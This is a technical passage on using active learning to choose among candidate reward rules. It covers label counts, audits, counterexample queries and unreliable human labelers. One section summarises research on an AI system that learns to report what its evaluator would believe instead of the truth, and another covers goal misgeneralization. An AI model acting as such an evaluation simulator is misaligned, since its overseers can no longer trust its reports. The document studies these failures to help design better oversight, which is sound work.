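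With a weaker assumption, the learner can still avoid most of the questions. Suppose the reward is a set of requirements, and each feature, including "no monster harmed", is either required or irrelevant. The learner can then show outcomes that each lack exactly one feature. If the labeler says no, the missing feature is required. Ten features take at most ten questions, one of which is about a level where the character does everything else right but harms a monster.

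This assumption can also fail undetected. Someone who wants the coin and at least one of the end and the wall will say yes when only the end or only the wall is missing. They give the same answers as someone who wants just the coin, so the learner would go on to reward a character that gets the coin and reaches neither.

### A feature that none of the heads learned

In experiments, a list can lack the right candidate because training never produced it. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph from the CIFAR dataset. In training, each picture predicted the label perfectly. In the test images, the four pictures no longer matched, and the researchers scored every head against each feature. The table gives the best head's accuracy for each feature; guessing would get 50%.

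| Feature | Best of two heads | Best of four heads | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR photograph | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

These figures already assume a perfect choice of head, so if people care about the photograph, no number of labels can raise the accuracy of four heads above 53.4%. On larger collages the best of four heads got 52.7%, so the small size of the pictures doesn't seem to be the main reason. A rival method that trained 16 separate networks reached 58.4% on the small collages, but only 49.7% on the larger ones when Lee and colleagues ran it.

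A few labels might not reveal that no candidate is right. If four heads match the correct labels only by chance, independently of one another, the best of them will match about ten out of 16 on average, an apparent accuracy of 63%. The labels used to choose a head therefore overstate its accuracy, and a fair estimate needs new labels.

### Aiming for the best candidate on the list

When no candidate is right, learning theory uses a weaker goal, known as the agnostic setting. The learner only has to find a candidate with an error rate of at most ν + ε, where ν is the error rate of the best candidate on the list and ε is a chosen tolerance.

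With two candidates, the number of labels this takes is easy to work out. Only the disagreement region, a share p of all cases, can make one candidate better than the other. Suppose that the better candidate matches the person's label on a share a of that region. The other then matches it on 1 − a, and the gap between their error rates is p(2a − 1). If the gap is at most ε, either choice is acceptable. If it is larger, then a is above one half by more than ε/(2p). By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of n random labels from the region favours the worse candidate with probability at most exp(−n(ε/p)²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives

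n = 2(p/ε)² ln(1/δ)

This is the formula for repeating a question, with ε/p in place of 1 − 2q. For p = 8%, ε = 1% and δ = 0.05, it gives 384 labels. If one of the two candidates were exactly right and the person made no mistakes, one label would be enough.

The count depends on ν because p does. Wherever two candidates disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so p can't be larger than the sum of their error rates. In the hardest case that still matters, the worse candidate's error rate is just above ν + ε, which gives

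p ≤ 2ν + ε

to a close approximation. The next table puts this largest value of p into the formula, with ε = 2% and δ = 0.05.

| Error of the best candidate (ν) | Largest disagreement region | Labels that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 6 |
| 1% | 4% | 24 |
| 5% | 12% | 216 |
| 10% | 22% | 725 |
| 20% | 42% | 2,643 |

When ν is much larger than ε, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to ν²/ε². Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, proved that for any class of candidates there are situations in which every active learner, however it chooses what to ask, needs on the order of ν²/ε² labels. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, raised this lower bound to the order of dν²/ε², where d is the VC dimension. For the four rules d is 2, and for a list of K candidates it is at most log₂ K.

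The proof combines one very common case, whose label is obvious, with d − 1 rare cases whose labels are nearly coin flips. For ν = 10% and ε = 1%, the rare cases make up 24% of the total, and the better prediction for each of them matches the label only 58% of the time. Finding the better prediction for one rare case takes on the order of 144 labels. A passive learner needs more labels overall, on the order of dν/ε², because it uses 76% of them on the common case, while an active learner can use all of its labels on the rare ones.

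Labels like these could occur in CoinRun. If the character harms a monster in nearly half of the "coin only" levels, a person who objects to this will answer no to nearly half the questions about those levels. Rules that ignore monsters have to give the same answer for all of the levels, and the learner needs many labels to find out which answer is slightly better.

Random mistakes increase the number of labels needed much less if the right candidate is on the list. *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) credits Kääriäinen with showing that bounded noise, where the chance of a wrong label stays below one half by a fixed margin, changes the count only by constant and logarithmic factors. The savings can also remain without a right candidate if the goal is loose enough. According to Price and Zhou, the earliest algorithm for the agnostic setting finds a threshold on a line using on the order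 of log(1/ε) labels if ε is more than 16 times ν. In the monster example, ν is 9.5%, so no possible ε meets that condition.

For about two decades, researchers didn't know whether active learning helps with every class of candidates in the agnostic setting. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, proved that it does. The leading term in his algorithm's label count, which dominates when ε is small, is always the passive count multiplied by a factor proportional to ν. Earlier general guarantees also multiplied this term by the disagreement coefficient or something similar. For the coin rule with 15 exceptions, that coefficient is 15, which would have reduced a 20-fold saving at ν = 5% to 1.3-fold, ignoring constants. Hanneke removed the extra multiplier, but the lower limit of ν²/ε² still applies, so halving ε still quadruples the leading term.

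### How the best candidate can lose ground

A learner that weights candidates instead of deleting them can still miss the best one on its list. Price and Zhou show how this can happen with three candidates, called A, B and C here, and eight equally common cases.

| | Starting weight | Cases 1–4 | Cases 5–7 | Case 8 | Wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | 4 of 8 |
| B | 0.099999 | yes | no | no | 8 of 8 |
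| C | 0.000001 | no | yes | no | 1 of 8 |
| The person's answers | | no | yes | yes | |

C is easily the best candidate, but it starts with almost no weight. The greedy rule picks case 8 first, where B and C form the smaller side with a combined weight of 0.1. This is the only case C gets wrong, so when the person says yes, C loses weight along with B.

Suppose the learner assumes an error rate of 20%, so each answer changes the odds by a factor of four. After two answers about case 8, A has a weight of 0.993. A learner that stops at 0.99 would now choose A, which is wrong on half of all cases. Continuing would not help, because B and C are always together on the smaller side of case 8. That case therefore always has the most even split, and the learner keeps asking about it while C's weight falls.

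Price and Zhou's algorithm avoids this by drawing its questions at random from many informative cases, which limits the damage that one awkward case can do. C still loses weight at first. If the learner asks about each of cases 5 to 8 once, C's weight falls from 1 in a million to about 0.28 in a million, because A predicts all four answers and C predicts only three. But B gets all four wrong and loses weight much faster. After three such rounds C outweighs B, and the learner can move on to cases 1 to 4, where every answer favours C over A. Another 13 answers put C in front. (Price and Zhou's own update is much gentler than a factor of four, so their algorithm would need more answers, but the weights would rise and fall in the same order.)

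They prove that if some learner can reduce the error to the order of ν with m questions, their algorithm can do the same with on the order of m log K questions. The guarantee holds only when ε is at least a constant multiple of ν, so it doesn't ensure that the algorithm finds a candidate almost as good as the best one.

These results guarantee at most that the learner will find the best candidate on the list. A learner that finds C has met that guarantee, even though C is wrong on case 8. In the monster example, a learner that chooses "coin" has an excess error of zero but gives the wrong reward in 9.5% of levels. The learner can't work out that figure from the answers it collected, because they all came from the 8% of levels on which the rules disagree. The answers would have been the same whether "coin" was right on all the remaining levels or wrong on all of them.

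### Auditing random cases

To find errors that all the candidates share, somebody has to label cases on which they agree. The simplest way is an audit. After the learner has chosen a candidate, a person labels cases drawn at random from all cases, and a program compares these labels with the candidate's predictions. If the candidate has an error rate of e, the chance that n random cases show no error is (1 − e)ⁿ. A clean audit rules out an error rate of e or more with 95% confidence once this chance is at most 5%, which requires

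n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e)

| Error rate to rule out | Clean random cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

In the monster example, "coin" gets 9.5% of levels wrong, so an audit of 59 levels has a 99.7% chance of including at least one of its errors. The first error turns up after about 11 labels on average. Checking the rule therefore takes far more labels than choosing it from the four candidates, which took only two.

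An audit needs more labels if it has to tolerate a few errors. A candidate that is wrong on 1% of cases would satisfy someone who wants an error rate below 5%, but it has a 45% chance of failing an audit that requires 59 clean labels. Allowing one error raises the number of labels to 93. Mistakes by the human labeler raise the number further, because they make even a perfect candidate look faulty.

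Audits measure how often a candidate is wrong, but a rare error can still be serious. If the character harms a monster in one level out of 1,000, an audit of 299 levels will probably miss it. The error may also become more common. The "coin" reward gives an agent no reason to avoid monsters, so if running through them is the quickest way to the coin, an agent trained on that reward may learn to do it in most levels. The audit would have used levels played by an earlier agent that seldom ran through monsters. A second audit, on levels played by the newly trained agent, would cover the outcomes that the reward encourages.

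The learner can also mix audit questions with the questions that choose among candidates. Beygelzimer and colleagues have it decide at random whether to ask about each case, with a higher probability for more informative ones. A label that had a one in ten chance of being requested counts ten times, which corrects for the uneven sampling. They prove that every candidate's estimated error approaches its true error as long as no case has a probability below some fixed minimum. With a minimum of 10% and 1,000 levels in the monster example, the learner asks about roughly 92 of the 920 levels on which all four rules agree, and about nine of the answers contradict them.

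Measuring how bad the best candidate is requires a minimum probability, above zero, of asking for a label. In one version of the method, the probability depends only on how much the surviving candidates' predictions differ, so it is zero wherever they all agree. That version can still find the best candidate on the list, but it can't show how bad that candidate is.

### Asking for a counterexample

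Random sampling finds rare errors slowly, and a person may know where to look. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) studies a learner that can make two kinds of request. With LABEL, it asks for the correct label of a given case. With SEARCH, it asks for a case that every surviving candidate gets wrong, along with the correct label, or for confirmation that no such case exists. In the paper's example, an editor might notice obvious hate speech that a filter missed, or go looking for it.

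In the monster example, the learner could show a person the rule "coin" and ask for a level that the rule gets wrong. The person might describe a character that gets the coin and reaches the end but harms a monster. All four rules would reward that outcome, so this reply proves them all wrong, which no single question about a case where they disagree could do.

Beygelzimer and colleagues give the learner a nested sequence of classes of rules, each containing the one before. When a counterexample arrives, their algorithm, LARCH, moves to the smallest class with a rule that fits all the labels so far. If the four rules are the first class and all the rules for three features are the second, 64 rules in the second class fit the training record. Two answers about levels without harmed monsters and one counterexample have already settled three of the six open outcomes, so three more questions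 settle the rest.

If one of the classes contains a rule with no errors, LARCH needs at most k + log₂(1/ε) searches, where k is the position of the first such class. The searches can also greatly reduce the number of ordinary labels needed. To learn an interval that could lie anywhere on a line, a learner restricted to LABEL needs on the order of 1/ε labels, most of them just to locate the interval. Given one point inside it, the learner can find both ends by binary search with on the order of log(1/ε) labels.

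These guarantees assume a searcher who finds a counterexample whenever one exists. A real person may reply "nothing" because they didn't think of monsters, so a failed search doesn't limit the error rate the way 59 clean random labels do. Beygelzimer and colleagues also assume that a counterexample's label matches the one the best rule in the whole sequence would give. They consider this reasonable because people choose their own examples and can pick clear-cut ones. Finally, the sequence has to include a class that can represent the counterexample. If no rule in the sequence can detect whether a monster came to harm, the learner will get two levels with opposite labels that no rule can distinguish, and moving to a larger class won't help.

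*Robust Interactive Learning* covers a more limited request, in which the learner shows the person a set of cases and asks for one with a given label. For instance, it could show 100 levels that "coin" rewards and ask for any that deserves no reward. The person only has to check those levels, although they may have to look at all 100. The paper finds that such requests help a great deal when the best candidate is almost perfect but only modestly at higher noise rates, so they help least when the list of candidates is poor.

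### Asking for an explanation

A yes or no answer about a single case doesn't show what the person objected to. If someone answers "no, because it hurt the monster", they have named a feature that the four rules left out, and eliminating rules could not have revealed it.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes the closest recent experiment, in which the robot does the explaining. The robot first learns to carry a coffee cup from demonstrations by people who may have focused on keeping the cup upright and forgotten about the laptop on the table. It can't tell from the demonstrations whether they don't care about the laptop or just didn't think about it.

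It looks for such features by measuring how much each one varied across the demonstrations. The cup's angle will have varied little if people consistently kept the cup upright, but if the distance to the laptop varied widely, nobody was controlling it. The researchers simulate robots that do or don't account for each feature to find out how much variation to expect in each case, then use Bayes' rule to pick the set of features that people most likely neglected. The robot then reports that it is uncertain about, for example, the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take this into account.

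In a study with 12 participants and a real robot arm, each person gave demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out its current plan, and after hearing which feature the robot was unsure of. On average, the reward improved only when people were told the feature. The normalized score rose by 0.021 in that condition, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after watching the robot. People who had only watched the robot often misidentified the feature it had got wrong.

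Much of that gain came from how the robot used the demonstrations. After naming a feature, it weighted the new demonstrations on the assumption that people were attending to that feature. Without this weighting, the score in the named-feature condition fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other two conditions. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce the participants' workload, and five of them preferred it while five preferred watching the robot. The robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't measure the effect of wrong guesses.

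The robot can only name features it already has. Merker and colleagues assume a given set of them, and when the set includes irrelevant objects, a language model first removes the features it predicts a typical person wouldn't need for the task. If it removes one that matters, the robot never asks about it. The test for neglected features can also miss one that didn't vary in training. No monster ever came to harm in the toy's training levels, so by this test harm to monsters would look like something people had controlled carefully.

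Merker and colleagues suggest letting people reply in their own words, which could bring in a feature from outside the set. But a person who sees two levels without monsters has no reason to mention monsters, so it makes sense to ask for explanations during an audit, when a surprising answer has just shown that the chosen rule is wrong. Someone also has to turn the explanation into a feature that a program can measure, which increases the number of possible rules from four to 64. Even if the person's first two answers were about levels without harmed monsters and still count, identifying an arbitrary rule takes another four answers.

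## Why people may misjudge the cases on which candidates disagree

A question that separates the candidates must show a combination of features absent from the training data, such as a character at the end of the level without the coin. The person answering may never have seen that combination either. If the learner constructs cases to split the candidates evenly, those cases can be even less familiar.

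The counts so far used the same answer error rate q for every question. In practice, a hard question may take hours, get no answer, get an answer little better than a guess, or get the same wrong answer from everybody. Each of these problems changes the count differently.

### A blur between a 5 and a 7

In 1992, Baum and Lang reported an experiment that many researchers took as evidence against constructed questions. Bary (2015), in *Learning Using Local Membership Queries*, describes it in detail. The task was to tell two handwritten digits apart, starting from one image of each. Baum's algorithm uses binary search along the line between the two images, where every point is a blend of them, to find where the label changes. The direct way to run it was to flash blends on a screen and ask people to type the digit. Baum and Lang expected this to produce errors, so they instead let people scan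 through the blends with a mouse and click on one that seemed to be at the edge of recognizability.

Three standard methods that learned from extra labeled images did better. A rule that put the boundary halfway between the two starting images, without using the clicks, also did better, so the clicks seem to have been worse than no answers at all. Only a randomly oriented boundary through the midpoint did worse.

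Accounts of the failure differ. According to Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, the algorithm typically asked about something like a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people answered very inconsistently, as they usually do when asked exactly where a concept ends. *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011) treats a question about a fusion of a 3 and a 5 as wasted, because the user can't label it. But on Bary's account, people were searching for a boundary, which Bary considers an unintuitive task, rather than labeling images one at a time, and the algorithm made no use of further ordinary examples. So the experiment is good evidence that people can't locate a boundary precisely, but weaker evidence that they can't answer a yes-or-no question about a constructed case.

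Choosing from a short list often doesn't require finding a boundary. For example, a person can choose between "coin" and "end" without deciding how close to the coin is close enough.

### A cow in the desert

Suppose a classifier has seen only cows on grass and camels on sand. The candidates "cow" and "grass" disagree on a photograph of a cow in a desert. The combination is new to the classifier, but anyone who knows what a cow looks like can label it easily. The risk of misjudgment depends on whether the case is unfamiliar to the person labeling it. The moved coin in CoinRun, like the cow in the desert, is easy for people to judge, but the blurred digits were unfamiliar to people as well as to the classifier.

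Which kind of case a learner produces depends partly on its candidates. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, took nine models that recognize handwritten digits and built images on which two of them disagree. For models A and B and the digits 7 and 3, an image x gets the score

min{P_A(7 | x), 1 − P_A(3 | x), P_B(3 | x), 1 − P_B(7 | x)}

where P_A(7 | x) is the probability that x contains a 7 according to model A. The score is high only if A is confident of a 7 and no 3, while B is confident of the opposite. A program starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the score.

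When both models had learned only to map images to labels, the resulting images were mostly meaningless to people, even if one of the models had also trained on images that weren't digits. When one of the two classified images by modelling or reconstructing the digits themselves, the image was almost always recognizable as the digit that model predicted. Cases that look meaningless to people may therefore indicate that neither candidate relies on the features people use.

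Golan and colleagues showed 720 of the constructed images and 100 ordinary ones to 30 people, who rated how likely each digit was to be present. People could give every digit a low rating, which counts against both models. A forced choice between a 3 and a 7 would not have let them report that they saw neither.

More recent experiments measure how much people disagree about such images. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated 20,000 digit images, using an image generator to keep them close to real handwriting. Some images left a classifier undecided between two digits, and others made two classifiers disagree. The researchers excluded 154 of their 400 participants based on check questions. The other 246 gave 116,715 answers, about six per image. Their answers varied substantially on more than half of the images, but for about 80%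 of the images, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits.

These figures measure disagreement rather than error, because the generated images have no known correct labels. Some of the disagreement came from stable differences between people. Fitting a network to everyone's answers improved its predictions by about 20%, and fitting it further to one person's answers improved its predictions of that person's answers by about another 5%. This second gain was largest for the images people disagreed on most. More answers from one person would therefore settle only how that person sees the image.

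A similar study, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), used faces between two expressions, such as fear and surprise. The entropy of people's judgements was mostly between 0.5 and 2.0, where zero means that everyone agreed. Most judgements took between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, so the study measured first impressions.

### Counting hours instead of labels

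Counting labels ignores how long each answer takes. That is reasonable for pictures of CoinRun, but an expert might need four hours to judge a long program or a treatment plan. Two such questions take as much time as 480 one-minute questions.

A better measure is how much an answer is expected to narrow down the candidates per hour. Let a be the probability that the person says yes, given the current weights of the candidates, and let t be the time in hours. Then

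information per hour = [H(a) − H(q)] / t

where H(z) = −z log₂ z − (1 − z) log₂(1 − z). H(a) reaches its maximum of one bit when yes and no are equally likely, and H(q) is the amount lost to errors. The greedy rule looks only for an even split, so it ignores both q and t.

When two candidates are equally likely, one-minute glances with a 40% error rate give about 1.7 bits of information per hour, and so do half-hour reviews with a 2% error rate. Choosing by glances takes far more labels but about the same time, if their errors are independent. If people keep making the same mistake at a glance, the reviews are better.

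### Questions that get no answer

People may also decline to answer. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2016) gives a hypothetical example of somebody sorting web pages by whether they are about basketball. This is easy until a page about basketball jerseys comes up, and the person says "I don't know". After several similar pages, the person may suddenly decide how to treat all basketball clothing, and from then on has no trouble with it. In earlier experiments, people came to such sudden decisions separately for different groups of cases, such as pages about cooking supplies and pages about culinary services.

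In their model, each new case from an unfamiliar group has a probability β of triggering this moment, which they call an epiphany. (An oracle is the theory's word for whoever answers the questions.) Showing the same case again doesn't count. The wait is 1/β cases on average, and the learner leaves the surviving set unchanged each time it gets no answer. For one unfamiliar group, with a right candidate on the list, Huang and colleagues prove that abstention adds at most two terms to the usual count. One is the number of questions needed to learn from the familiar cases alone. The other is

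(3/β) ln(4/δ)

With δ = 0.05, this second term is 132 questions if β is 0.1 and 1,315 if β is 0.01. The learner can finish without an epiphany if the unfamiliar cases are rare enough or the candidates agree about them. But when every case is unfamiliar, a factor of 1/β is unavoidable. Choosing among rewards may come close to that situation, because the candidates disagree only where the record has no examples.

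If "coin only" and "end only" levels both puzzle a person, and β is 0.2, that person has to see an average of five levels of each kind before settling on a label for it. Getting two labels then takes ten questions or more. The model also assumes that the final label is correct.

Angluin and colleagues suggest not waiting at all. In one version of their theory, the learned rule may classify the "I don't know" cases either way. If a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter how a program classifies it. This is sensible for reading digits but riskier for a reward, because an agent may seek out unclear cases that the learned rule happens to reward.

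### Errors close to a coin flip

If the form has no "I don't know" option, someone who is unsure has to guess. The number of answers needed to settle a question is proportional to 1/(1 − 2q)², so it rises steeply as q approaches one half. The table allows a failure probability of 0.005 for one question.

| Answer error rate (q) | 1/(1 − 2q)² | Fixed number of answers | Average answers when stopping at a lead |
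|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 30 | 6.6 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 265 | 69.5 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 1,060 | 268 |

Suppose a learner assumes that q, the chance that an answer is wrong, is 0.2 for every question, and so stops collecting answers once one option leads by four votes. It will choose the wrong option 16% of the time on a question where q is actually 0.4, and 31% of the time where q is 0.45. When q is above one half, collecting more answers makes the majority more likely to be wrong. At q = 0.6, the majority of 265 answers is wrong at least 99.5% of the time.

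Binary search leads to these hard questions, since each step moves closer to the boundary. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, analyse people whose error rate at a distance Δ from the boundary is at most

½(1 − CΔᵇ)

where C and b are constants. At worst, 1 − 2q is then CΔᵇ, and finding a boundary to within ε takes on the order of ε⁻²ᵇ answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. With b = 1, each halving of ε quadruples the count. With a constant error rate, it would add only about one more question to settle.

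A short list of candidates limits how close the questions get to the person's boundary, but the last questions can still need many answers. Take the 16 candidates that reward getting within some number of steps of the coin, and suppose the person wants "within 5 steps". Place the boundary at 5.5 steps, and let the person's error rate at a distance of Δ steps from it be ½(1 − Δ/8). Binary search asks in turn about distances of 8, 4, 6 and 5 steps from the coin. For a total failure probability of 1%, repeating each question a fixed number of times takes 123, 341, 3,068 and 3,068 answers. After the first 464 answers, only the candidates from 4 to 7 steps remain. The other 6,136 answers choose among those four, and somebody who can hardly tell 5 steps from 6 may not mind which of them is chosen.

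If people abstain more often the closer a case is to the boundary, the pattern of their abstentions can be used to find the boundary with far fewer questions. The algorithm of Yan and colleagues asks repeatedly about points a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along the remaining interval. If people answer significantly more often at the first point than at the middle one, the boundary must be closer to the middle one, and the algorithm discards the first quarter.

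When the abstention rate is 1 − Δᵃ, this takes on the order of ε⁻ᵃ questions, while an earlier method took ε⁻⁽ᵃ⁺²ᵇ⁾. For a = b = 1 and ε = 1%, that is 100 questions instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The advantage disappears if the abstention rate is flat around the boundary, but it is still a reason to offer "I don't know" as an answer and record how often people choose it.

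### When one candidate is the evaluator's own opinion

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that learns to judge whether code is correct from examples that an engineer has labeled. Even if every label is right, the labels fit two candidates, "the code is correct" and "the engineer would call the code correct". These disagree only about code that the engineer would misjudge, for example because a bug is too subtle to notice. If the system asks the engineer about that code, the answer always matches the second candidate, because that candidate predicts the engineer's answers.

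More labels therefore make the choice worse. The engineer mislabels every disputed piece of code, but a learner that assumes an error rate of 0.2 multiplies the odds in favour of the second candidate by four for each one, or by about a million after ten. Keeping candidates that disagree with a few labels does not help, because the second candidate agrees with all of them. A panel of engineers who all overlook the same bugs would make the same errors.

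Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including those about things the people asking can't observe. Friedl and colleagues formalize it with diagrams that show which variables affect which others and what each party can see. An honest system gives the answer it considers most probable, whereas an "evaluation simulator" gives the answer the evaluator considers most probable.

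They prove two results about robustly capable systems, which act optimally for their objective however conditions change. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, as long as the training strategy does not favor some robustly capable systems over others.

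The second result shows that an outcome is possible but not how likely it is. It would not apply to a training strategy that favoured honest systems. Friedl and colleagues hope that methods for interpreting a system's internals could supply the missing feedback. They assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. Unpredictable mistakes are less damaging, because a system can't learn to imitate them and may still do best by being honest.

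To rule out the second candidate, the learner needs evidence that doesn't depend on the engineer's judgement. One source is a better instrument. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846 Johann Galle observed the planet with a telescope and corrected the calculated position by one degree. For code, somebody could plant a subtle bug and so know the right answer without finding it, though this only tests for the kinds of bug people know how to plant.

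Unreliable judgements also affect training methods that seek out disputed cases. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) train an agent against an adversary that chooses the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible policy. For example, if a mouse runs to the corner where the cheese usually lies, the adversary moves the cheese until the mouse learns to follow it. They prove that an agent that comes close to the best result against this adversary can't misgeneralize badly, whereas ordinary training allows misgeneralization if the levels that distinguish the goals are rare enough.

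However, the paper assumes that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels, and warns that real rewards may be misspecified in such corner cases. If people supplied the reward and misjudged these cases, the adversary could concentrate training on their mistakes.

### Concepts with no settled extension

A right answer may not exist. Armstrong, who thinks that some concepts have several legitimate extensions, asks what the right extension of "liberty" would be. In another of his examples, somebody genetically engineers a humanoid race that strongly wants to be slaves but doesn't enjoy it. People who agree about liberty in every familiar case could disagree about whether freeing this race would respect its liberty.

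The formulas for noisy answers give the same result whether people really disagree or the question is merely hard. If 55% of answers are yes and 45% are no, a learner may treat the no answers as errors, with an error rate of q = 0.45. After 1,060 answers it would choose "yes" with confidence, although nearly half of the people may have thought carefully and reached the opposite view.

A much smaller test, in which each person judges two different cases of the same kind, can tell the two situations apart. Only about half of them will give the same answer twice if everyone is close to guessing, but nearly all will if they hold stable views. When q is 0.45, the chance that all ten people in a group give the same answer twice is about 0.1%. If the views are stable, collecting more labels cannot determine whose view should count. The learner can instead keep both candidates and look for behaviour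 that does well under each, as ACE's prudent agent did in CoinRun.

*Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, a short essay, argues more generally that an AI system can't learn human concepts from factual questions alone, such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", while leaving judgements of value to people. According to the essay, people revise their concepts in sufficiently strange situations, and how they revise them depends on what they value. Factual answers about ordinary situations contain no information about those values, so they can't determine how people would extend a concept. The essay gives no experiment or proof.

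If the argument is right, it affects how the questions should be worded. In a strange enough level, people may have no settled answer to a factual question like "Did the character get the coin?" They can answer "Does this deserve reward?", which is a question about value, without first deciding what counts as getting the coin.

### Concepts that nobody can picture

With an image classifier, a program can display the disputed images. In a more advanced AI system, the concepts to be distinguished might be two abstract parts of its model of the world that have no names and can't be pictured. It is unclear how anyone would write a program to ask a person about them.

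If the system's designers could make it want to find out what people mean, it might be able to use its own intelligence to work out how to ask them. But its motivation would then shape the questions, so the answers could not serve as an independent check on that motivation.

Another option is to show people the consequences. A person doesn't have to know how a network represents "coin" or "end" to judge a level in which the character runs past the coin. This works only if the candidates lead to outcomes that differ in ways people can assess. It fails for the code with a hidden bug, which looks the same to the engineer as working code.

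### Making the questions easier to judge

Several cases often separate the same candidates, and the learner doesn't have to pick the one with the most even split. For the coin rule with 15 possible exceptions, it can ask about 15 levels with one unfamiliar feature each or four levels with eight each. Suppose people are wrong 5% of the time about the simple levels and 35% of the time about the combined ones. If somebody wants the plain rule and the learner accepts a 1% chance of failure, it needs about 50 answers on average to settle the 15 simple questions and about 133 to settle the four combined ones. The combined levels need fewer answers only if their error rate is at most about 26%.

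In a 2012 proposal that Bary builds on, the learner may ask only about cases close to an example in the training set. Bary studies the strictest version, in which each question changes one feature of a training example. "Coin only" and "end only" both qualify, because each differs in one feature from the outcome in which both happened. Bary also asked crowdworkers for information about tweets similar to what such questions would give, and found that it let a classifier learn from fewer examples.

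To choose easier cases, the learner needs to predict which ones people will find hard. A classifier's own uncertainty may be a poor guide. For one of the networks that Wei and colleagues tested, the correlation between its uncertainty and people's disagreement was only 0.08, though it rose to 0.74 after the network was trained on human answers. So a first round of answers can help select the questions for the next. But selecting cases doesn't help when one candidate is the evaluator's own opinion, because the evaluator is wrong about every case where that candidate differs from the truth.

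Splitting a hard question into parts can also reduce the error rate. Suppose people judge a whole program correctly only 60% of the time, but judge each of its ten parts correctly 98% of the time. Settling the whole question with a failure probability of 0.5% takes 69.5 answers on average. Asking about each part until one answer leads by two votes takes about 21 short answers, and the chance of getting at least one part wrong is about 0.4%. This assumes that the program works whenever all its parts do, so these questions would not reveal a fault in how two parts interact.

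Using several judges reduces errors that differ from person to person, but the choice of judges can still affect the result. In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues fitted networks to individual participants, then generated images meant to make two particular people see different digits. When the two people chose different target digits, their choices matched the predicted direction about 12% more often than with the general set of images. If one person answers every question, how that person sees an ambiguous case may determine which candidate is chosen.

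Finally, people can be given more time to answer. In the faces study, people answered in about a second. They might agree more after thinking, or at least learn that they are unsure. In the model of Huang and colleagues, an epiphany requires several different cases of the same kind, so a learner could show such cases together and let people revise their first answers. Huang and colleagues also cite evidence that the content and order of earlier questions influence later answers. Showing each person the cases in a different order would help show whether the order had determined the outcome.

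## Setting a question budget and deciding when to stop

The budget has to cover choosing one of the four rules and auditing it. If answers are wrong with probability q = 0.2, choosing takes about 13 answers on average, because each of the two questions is repeated until one answer leads by four votes. The audit uses 59 random cases, enough to rule out an error rate of 5% or more if the chosen rule gets them all right. The audit labels are also wrong a fifth of the time, so each case needs several labels and a vote.

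A lead of four is too small for the audit. It produces a wrong verdict on one case in 257, which is tolerable for two questions, but the audit has 59 cases, and a perfect rule could fail by accident on any of them.

| Lead required on each case | Chance that a perfect rule fails the audit | Average answers for 59 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21% | 390 |
| 5 | 5.6% | 491 |
| 6 | 1.4% | 590 |
| 7 | 0.4% | 688 |

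Meyerson and colleagues give a formula for the smallest lead at which all s verdicts are right with probability t:

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln(q/(1 − q)), rounded up

For s = 59 and t = 0.95, the formula gives 5.08, so the lead has to be six. Each case then takes 10 answers on average, and the total budget is 13 + 590 = 603 answers. At ten seconds per answer, that is about an hour and 40 minutes. Choosing the rule takes 2% of that time.

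The audit needs far fewer answers if the lead required is uneven. Most cases should confirm a good rule, so the auditor can accept a confirmation at a lead of two and still require a lead of six for a contradiction. A confirmed case then takes 3.3 answers on average. With the smaller lead, the auditor misses about 6% of real errors, but adding four cases makes up for that. The audit then takes about 210 answers for 63 cases, with the same 1.4% chance of a false alarm.

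These figures all assume independent errors. If people always misread one random case in 50, a perfect rule has a 70% chance of failing on at least one of 59 cases, and requiring a larger lead would not prevent this.

### Abstention and harder cases

Some answers will be unusable, such as "I don't know". If a share v of the answers is usable, the number of questions needed goes up by a factor of 1/v, as it does when Meyerson and colleagues discard suspect responses. In the next table, the chance of choosing the wrong rule is below 1% and the chance of a false alarm in the audit is below 5%, with the same lead used in both directions.

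| Conditions | Choosing | Audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.2 | 13 | 590 | 603 |
| q = 0.2, and 20% of answers are "I don't know" | 17 | 737 | 754 |
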